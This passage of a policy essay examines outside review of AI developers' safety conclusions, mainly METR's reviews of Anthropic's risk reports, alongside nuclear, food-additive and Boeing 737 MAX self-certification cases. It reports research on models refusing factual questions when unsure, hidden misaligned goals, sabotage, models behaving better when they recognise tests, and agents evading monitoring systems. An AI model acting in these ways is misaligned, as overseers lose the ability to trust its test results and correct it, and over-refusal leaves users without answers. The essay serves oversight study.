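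Whether an objection keeps a question open also depends on its content. Christiano's warning was about the state of the world and did not identify a flaw in any one model's assessment, so it is a reason for stronger safeguards generally but does not show that a particular verdict is in doubt. If an expert instead says "the model ran out of reasoning budget on the virology task", the developer can check that claim in an afternoon and, if it is false, close the question again.

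The TASTE researchers' recorded discussions suggest that a short exchange can resolve many disputes. About 17% of their disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, and another 9% because one person did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. Only new evidence can settle these disagreements, and they are the best sign that a factual question is still open.

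A further 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty differently. Similarly, two safety experts may agree that a model carries a 1% risk but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Another test would not resolve their disagreement, which does not make the 1% less certain.

### Acting without an answer

A developer that cannot settle a safety question can act as if the worrying answer were true. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons. It applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without establishing that the model needed them, though it did rule out the need for the next level.

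Adopting safeguards while the question stays open is often the best choice, because they can be worth having across a wide range of answers. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are then worth their cost whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%. The developer should therefore adopt them even if experts disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 50%. The threshold is so low because wrongly leaving out the safeguards would cost far more than wrongly adding them, a consideration known as inductive risk.

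In its August 2026 estimate, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low. Mowshowitz explains that the company's arguments pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He agreed with that choice, even though he found several of the arguments weak. A rating like this is useful to outsiders only if the company says how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from doubt about the evidence.

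Precaution has its own weaknesses. A developer that already treats a model as dangerous has less reason to pay for the difficult study needed to find out whether it is, so the question may stay open through successive generations of models. Precaution also makes safety depend on the safeguards, and the eleven-month gap in blocking on Anthropic's contractor platforms began the same month the company adopted the stricter protections.

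A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability in a model can respond with stronger safeguards only if it has them. Classifiers can stop a novice from getting instructions out of a model, but they offer less protection against a model that can work around the people and programs monitoring it. If a developer cannot rule out that ability and has no safeguard that would withstand it, the remaining precaution is not to use the model, even inside the company.

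## What outside reviewers found when they checked developers' conclusions

Outsiders have now checked enough of the developers' conclusions to give some idea of whether reviewers find what insiders miss. The fullest record concerns whether Anthropic's models had begun to automate AI research, or at least to speed it up dramatically, a question the company answered three times in 2026. Anthropic thinks this risk is more likely to transform the world than any other it tracks. Models that help build better models could bring many other dangers closer, and a country that got far enough ahead could upset the balance of power.

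### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do everything its researchers did.

Anthropic's tests gave this argument little support. On one set of research problems, Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. The designer of another set had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

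Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not. They said the model could not manage a vague task lasting a week and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that the model had raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of output.

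A company can have good reasons to turn to other evidence after its model exceeds a limit the company set, even though doing so looks suspicious. The limit was one person's judgement, and people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But a survey can replace a test only if the survey's results would have been different had the model been dangerous.

### What METR found in the survey

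METR began examining the argument in March, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the survey was weak evidence of safety.

The main problem was the list of possible answers. The most reassuring one, "unlikely within 3 months", was defined as a chance below 50%, so it covered both a 45% chance and a one in 1,000 chance. The result would have looked the same if every respondent had believed that the model had a 40% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher by summer, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an answer such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any number.

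The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the level of protection Anthropic would need if the model were dangerous in this way, and staff read in the first line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that anyone had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But nobody checked whether the other 11 had also misread the question, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

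One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR pointed out that an accurate summary would have been that one person did not answer and 15 put the chance below 50%. The error is small, but it shows what outside review can add, because someone reading only the published sentence about the survey could not have known that an answer was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes.

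METR's most important objection was to the argument rather than the survey. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully replace researchers, but that did not rule out the danger of much faster progress. Progress could speed up that much without any researcher losing their job if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

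Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had considered only the evidence in the original report.

Those months of public use came after Anthropic released the model. Although METR's agreement in May is good evidence that the February conclusion was correct, it therefore does not show that Anthropic was entitled to treat the question as settled in February.

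### A number just below two

By August the question had shifted from whether models could replace researchers to how much they were speeding up research. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

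METR also read a private version of the August report, which was worded less confidently than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

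The company's own figure for the speedup was 1.97. Describing it as less than two was accurate, but a reader who learned only that might imagine 1.3 or 1.6. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

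METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk is high.

The exact position of the threshold matters because it is also one of the two conditions for mandatory external review under Anthropic's policy, along with significant redactions. When Anthropic concluded that it was just below the threshold, it in effect also concluded that its policy did not require it to let anyone check that conclusion. METR checked the conclusion at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the review, but another developer with the same rule and the same number could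 have kept both to itself.

The estimate was 1.97 with a wide margin of error, so the true value could almost as easily be above two as below it. In August, Anthropic in effect required a positive finding that the value was above two. If it had treated doubt here as it does on the question of novices and biological weapons, it would have declared the threshold met.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

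METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models also came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

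They estimate a speedup of about 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) for well-specified tasks, measured against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the company's best scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

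When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it put the speedup at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. A reviewer with access only to public models would have had less reason to believe that anything had changed.

The estimate also depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

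The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 in a different way, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). He argued that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Without the jump, the rest of the line is less steep. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

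Ord's objection is a good one against the case METR was able to publish, and any answer to it is in the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR also admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because it helps to have several groups interpret ambiguous evidence, and outsiders have only METR's interpretation.

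In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. Its staff were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. They gave little weight to informal polls on the company's messaging system, Slack, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Employees had answered with little thought, and a programmer who finishes sooner does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had distrusted the February survey partly because people judge such things badly, and it is reassuring that it applied the same doubt to polls that pointed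 towards danger.

METR listed several ways its estimate could be wrong. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The index covers work that is easy to mark, and messier research may not have sped up as much. METR's staff saw no obstacle likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. However, they had little confidence in that finding, and they changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the study.

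In the spring, the reviewers had probably also failed to notice that progress was speeding up. While reviewing the February report, METR saw some of Anthropic's data on the pace of progress and found it generally consistent with the company's summary that the pace was steady. Its later study dates the speedup from October 2025, so by then it had probably been under way for months. A few months of noisy scores may not have been enough to reveal it, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The reviewers did correctly point out in May that Anthropic's argument ignored acceleration short of full automation.

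### Anthropic changes its answer

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the study, thought the findings meant Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish said on 5 November that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis. Rodriguez reports that the company had planned to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal AI development by then. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

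It is unclear from this sequence how much METR's work changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had newer models in November than in August. It was also about to sell shares and could face lawsuits if it misled investors about an important fact. McCandlish's statement suggests that some people at Anthropic were already close to METR's view. METR's report did make the August answer harder to repeat, because anyone could now compare it with an outside estimate.

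Because of the new answer, Anthropic now meets the first condition for mandatory external review, so its next risk report will need external review if the company significantly redacts it. Anthropic will probably redact it that much, because a full account of automated research would have to discuss the causes of the speedup, and the company kept those causes out of METR's study.

### Agreement on sabotage

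METR's earliest reviews of Anthropic's arguments concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model uses its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

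For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts. It broadly agreed with the rating but thought some of the supporting claims were weak. METR also said its method would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough. The model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor bad behaviour that the tests had missed, so they might have missed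 other problems too. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

That last remark resembles METR's reasoning about automated research. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's verdict partly because the model had already been released and nothing terrible had happened. A reviewer judging a model before release doesn't have this evidence. This evidence is also weaker for sabotage than for most dangers, because a model that was good at sabotage would try not to cause a noticeable incident.

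The sensitivity of the tests matters even more to the argument in Anthropic's August report, where the company claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden bad goals that are present in every situation. It supports this with four weaker claims. Two are that experience with earlier models and test results from the current ones each make such goals unlikely. The other two are that experience with models researchers deliberately trained to be bad and the company's knowledge of how it trained the current models each make such goals somewhat unlikely.

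Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all depend on the same thing. Suppose each reason alone would halve the odds of hidden bad goals. If the reasons are independent, together they cut the odds to a sixteenth of what they were. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the company would have noticed bad goals in them, and it looked for those goals with similar tests. If the tests cannot detect some kind of misalignment, two of the four reasons fail together, and the other two cut the odds only to a quarter.

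*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's examination of this part of the August report. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Reviewers who have only the report can find a missing step in an argument like the one about hidden goals, but they cannot tell whether the facts it relies on are true.

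The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model can catch errors in reasoning, but this part of the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, and a reader who doubts that they can has little reason to be reassured by Claude's opinion.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in both sabotage reports and both sections on automated research. Anthropic's conclusions may be reliable, or the ratings may be so broad that almost any reasonable reviewer could accept them. Four cases are too few to tell. Even if METR had chosen them at random and judged each one perfectly, a company that was wrong half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right in all four. The cases also weren't chosen at random, because Anthropic decided which reports to write and took part in the reviews voluntarily. A company with something to hide might therefore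 not appear in the record at all.

METR has also made assessments that do not start from a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because one reviewer assessed all four companies over the same period, readers can compare them, which they cannot do when each company writes its own report under its own headings. METR stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

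### Tests by rivals and governments

A rival company has the skills to test a model and some reason to find faults in it. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70% of the time on one test. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

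The companies compared the models' behaviour but did not examine each other's arguments that their models were safe to release. Each had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which may have given those models an advantage. Rivals that test each other regularly might go easy in the hope of the same treatment, but that doesn't seem to have happened here, since the published results were unflattering to both companies.

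Governments have also tested models. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that in later testing the American centre had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that one weakness the government testers found had led it to restructure its safeguards.

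These are the clearest successes in the record. A tester who gets past a safeguard can show the company that it has failed, so the company does not have to accept anyone's judgement about whether a risk is low or very low. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had similar success when they spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

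A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw, because the safeguard may be good or the testers may have had too little time. Demonstrations also work best for safeguards and for behaviour that testers can provoke. Testers can't show in a short test, for example, that a company's research has doubled in speed.

Reviewers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. METR has partnered with the UK institute. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. Sharing methods helps a small field improve quickly, but it makes agreement between two assessors less reassuring.

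### The gap that reviewers did not find

During the eleven-month gap in blocking on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the contractors held about 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web, or roughly 400,000 a day.

Anthropic later corrected the February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, explaining that its report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Real-time classifiers were the first protection listed in support of that rating.

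METR was reviewing parts of the same February report in March and April. It did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in the field. So nobody outside Anthropic was checking the claim in the report that depended on a false belief, while outsiders were discussing the wording of a staff survey with the company.

A review of those sections might not have helped. Reviewers working only from the report would have found a sensible argument that classifiers reduce the risk, and nothing about contractors to make them suspicious. An ordinary security auditor might have asked where the filters ran sooner than a biologist would.

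The contractors had unauthorised access to models for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, this included Mythos Preview, again without the biological filters. Anthropic learned about the access only from an outside tip, and then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

Anthropic found the eleven-month gap itself and published it voluntarily. This counts in favour of its internal checks, even though they took almost a year. Such disclosures also make developers harder to compare. Most of the known errors in developers' safety conclusions are Anthropic's, at least partly because Anthropic publishes long risk reports, lets METR see the private versions and corrects its mistakes in public. A developer that does none of this will have fewer known errors, even if its conclusions are no better.

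## What happened in other industries that let companies decide

The record of outside review in AI is short and mostly concerns one company. The record is much longer in three American industries where companies may decide whether a safety question needs the regulator's review. Food companies have done so since 1958 and nuclear plant operators since 1962. Aircraft makers do so through employees who check designs on the regulator's behalf.

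### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

To get a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a nuclear plant's owner submits a safety analysis report that describes the plant and the calculated consequences of various accidents. The plant changes afterwards as worn parts are replaced, and the NRC could not approve every new valve. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 therefore sets out which changes the owner may make without the NRC's prior approval.

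Until 1999, a nuclear plant's owner had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), a change did if it might make an accident or malfunction covered by the plant's safety analysis report more likely or more harmful, if it might create a new type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced certain safety margins.

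The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it. An engineer who is sure that a new pump is safe may not want to write that it raises an unreviewed safety question. The new rule covers only whether the owner needs a licence amendment, which is how the NRC gives its approval. AI developers make the same two decisions at every release, and the name of a test can lead them to confuse the two as well.

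The current rule, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires an amendment if a change affects the operating limits written into the licence. It also requires one if the change would do any of these things:

- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely
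- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation used in the report

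Without the last criterion, an owner could hide a worse result by calculating it differently. An owner may adjust part of a method if the results are cautious or essentially the same, or switch to another method that the NRC has approved for the intended use.

For radiation doses, the NRC defined "minimal" with a number. The calculated dose may rise by up to 10% of the gap between its present value and the legal limit, provided it stays within any lower guideline for that type of accident. In the NRC's examples, the limit for a dose to the thyroid is 300 rem and the guideline for an accident while handling fuel is 75 rem. An owner may raise the dose from 50 rem to 70 without approval, because 10% of the gap is 25. Raising it from 25 rem to 65 needs approval, even though the final dose is lower, because 10% of the gap is only 27.5. The rule therefore limits how far the dose can move from the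 value the NRC accepted, as well as how high it can go.

Small changes can still add up, because each is measured from the latest calculation. If an accident has no lower guideline, ten changes that each use the full 10% would raise a dose of 25 rem to about 204. An NRC advisory committee complained in 1999 that the 10% figure wasn't sufficiently justified, although the agency's staff and the industry both agreed to it.

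The owner of a nuclear plant must write down why a change needs no licence amendment and send the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every two years. The owner keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. NRC inspectors check a sample every three years.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014) says that owners carry out about 475 screenings per reactor each year to see whether the eight criteria apply, but only about five full evaluations. Owners must keep written reasons for the evaluations. Industry guidance tells them to document the screenings too, but under their own procedures. A mistake in screening can therefore leave the weakest record.

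### San Onofre

In the 2000s, the steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California were wearing out. A steam generator is a huge heat exchanger in which water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water outside them. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, ordered four new ones for its two reactors, in a project expected to cost about $680 million. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and new bars to stop the tubes vibrating. Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would replace the generators under 50.59. It sought approval for some changes to operating limits but concluded that the replacement itself didn't need approval.

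On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after about 11 months in use, and Edison shut the reactor down. The estimated radiation dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the yearly limit, but more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against their neighbours, and eight failed pressure tests. In June 2013 Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good.

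*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), the NRC's internal review, traced the wear to a design error. Conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers expected, so the tubes vibrated into one another. Edison applied the eight criteria without knowing about the error. It marked seven of them "not applicable" and discussed only its methods of calculation.

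Dapas and colleagues concluded that 50.59 was still adequate and was unrelated to the cause of the leak. Other regulations, not 50.59, require the owner to verify a design before applying it. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design, a violation it rated as having low to moderate safety significance.

The inspector general was less satisfied, because Edison's screening had left out at least 14 changes in methods of calculation. Three NRC inspectors had examined the file in 2009 as one of 35 items and found nothing wrong. The inspector mainly responsible was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and recalled spending two or three days on the file. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to conclude that Edison needed no amendment.

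NRC managers still disagreed about this afterwards. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have asked for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The acting head of the reactor office said he could not tell. In October 2015, NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* held that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule. It recorded only a minor violation, for not properly explaining the switch from one computer program to another.

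That switch shows how people can argue over even a precise criterion. The rule allows a new method if the NRC has approved it for the "intended" application. The inspector general pointed out that NRC staff had closed the matter in 2012 because other plants had used the program in "similar" applications. According to the 2015 decision, the NRC had in fact approved the program for the intended application.

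The NRC is probably right that Edison, given what it believed, would have broken no rule by answering the eight questions as it did. But letting the owner answer them has a weakness, because the mistake that made the generators dangerous also made them seem to need no review. A license amendment would have brought in NRC specialists and given the public a chance to request a hearing. It is uncertain whether the specialists would have found the error, since officials who say they would have rejected the design already know that it failed.

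Edison had given the NRC plenty of notice, but the NRC made poor use of such information. The inspector general examined how NRC staff handled 21 recent updates to plants' safety reports and found that they had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. They took more than a year to review nine others. Only two of the reviews mentioned the summaries of changes that plant owners had made on their own authority.

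A July proposal from the NRC would give owners more freedom, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It would let them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Owners with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also change those methods without NRC review in cases that now require it. Such a programme might catch errors that a list of questions misses, but it would rely even more on the owner's calculations.

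### Food ingredients that experts recognise as safe

A company that wants to put a new additive in food normally needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1958 Congress made an exception for substances "generally recognized as safe", which at first meant ingredients such as vinegar and flour. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, and it does not have to tell the FDA.

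The test is demanding as written. Mondaq's *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule On Substances Generally Recognized* (2026) explains that qualified experts must generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use, based on scientific evidence or, for older ingredients, common use in food before 1958. The scientific evidence must be as good as the FDA would need to approve an additive, and it must be common knowledge among experts that the substance is reasonably certain to do no harm.

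Like acte clair, the test depends on what other competent people would conclude. A company with an excellent but secret study should therefore fail it, because other experts cannot recognise findings they haven't seen. But a company that never discloses its decision can claim that experts agree without giving them a chance to object.

In a 2013 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues examined who made 451 safety determinations that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22.4% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose made 13.3%. Expert panels made the other 64.3%, but the manufacturer or its consultant picked the members. At least one of ten frequent panellists sat on 225 of the 290 panels.

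These figures make agreement among the experts much less reassuring, because a company can keep hiring panellists who tend to say yes. The figures do not show that any ingredient was unsafe, and the study covered only the decisions that companies chose to show the FDA.

In 2022, the meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil and leek dish containing tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA received roughly 400 reports of illness, some involving liver problems, and the company recalled the dish. Nobody had sent the FDA a safety notice for tara flour, so the agency had no file to consult. In May 2024 the FDA announced that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe, which made it an unapproved additive, but said it had found no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak. The case is good evidence that companies can sell an ingredient without the general recognition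 of safety that the law requires, though only weak evidence that letting companies decide made people ill.

The FDA does not know how many food ingredients companies have introduced without notifying it. It has filed more than 1,200 voluntary notices from companies since the late 1990s. Food Ingredients First's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications as US moves to define ultra-processed foods* (2026) reports an outside estimate that companies had introduced about 1,000 other substances by 2011 without sending a notice. The agency says it cannot verify that estimate. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) adds that a government audit pointed out the gap in 2010.

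In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore closing this route to market. The FDA published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), in August 2026 and is accepting comments until 9 December. The proposal would require companies to notify the agency of the basis for their conclusion, with some exceptions, such as uses it has already reviewed. For a year, companies could report ingredients already on the market without sending the safety data.

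The FDA's proposed GRAS rule would require companies to notify the agency, but not to get its approval. They could sell an ingredient before the FDA finished its review, which could take up to 360 days (Mondaq, *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). At an October webinar, FDA officials stressed that the legal exemption from approval would remain (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026).

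The proposal specifies no penalty for a company that does not notify the FDA, though the agency would be more likely to examine its ingredient later. That threat is weak because the agency has to learn about the ingredient first. National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes that the FDA had long argued that compulsory notices would take too much staff time. The law firm AGG, in *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), expects a significant legal challenge.

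### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA is supposed to check the most critical and unusual parts itself, but it relies heavily on information from the manufacturer to identify them.

How much scrutiny a system gets also depends on how bad its failure would be. FAA guidance ranks failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. No single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure.

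Boeing gave the 737 MAX new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots asking for it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Boeing therefore let MCAS act on a reading from a single sensor.

According to a timeline of the 737 MAX's certification that the Transportation Department's inspector general published in June 2020, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would act only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing these changes. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about them, but key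 certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

Boeing also had reason to doubt the "major" rating. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. It also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become.

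In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA's training officials. Most of the money went to compensate airlines, and the criminal penalty was about $244 million.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA may not delegate certain findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. That check addresses the error in the MCAS rating, which depended on a guess about how pilots would behave.

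### How the safeguards compare

| | Nuclear plant changes | Food ingredients | Certification of the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the test is | Eight written criteria, some with numbers | Strict standard, but the company decides whether experts agree | Defined failure ratings, based on assumptions about pilots |
| Records | Written reasons, mainly for full evaluations; NRC can inspect them | Company's own file; FDA publishes voluntary notices | Certification files that the FAA can inspect |
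| Notice to the regulator | Summary at least every two years | None required; proposed in 2026 | Required, but key officials did not learn of the expanded software |
| Penalties | Violations graded by safety significance | None proposed for failing to notify | Criminal settlement after two crashes |

Clear criteria made the nuclear decisions easiest to check. Years later, the inspector general could compare Edison's screening with its safety report and count the methods the screening had left out. When a food company concluded that experts would agree with it but didn't publish that conclusion, nobody could check it this way.

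San Onofre and the 737 MAX failed for different reasons and needed different remedies. No one at Edison seems to have recognised the vibration problem, so a stricter duty to disclose would have achieved little, but an independent check of the design might have found the problem. Some people at Boeing knew that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic, so a stricter duty to disclose, with protection for employees who spoke up, could have saved lives.

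These cases cannot show how often companies decide wrongly, because investigations follow failures, not uneventful decisions. Of the 65 US plants with steam generators, 53 have replaced them under 50.59, and San Onofre is the notorious case. US passenger airlines had no fatal crash between February 2009 and the MAX disasters, while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work. The NRC leaves positive findings out of its routine inspection reports because it has no objective criteria for judging them.

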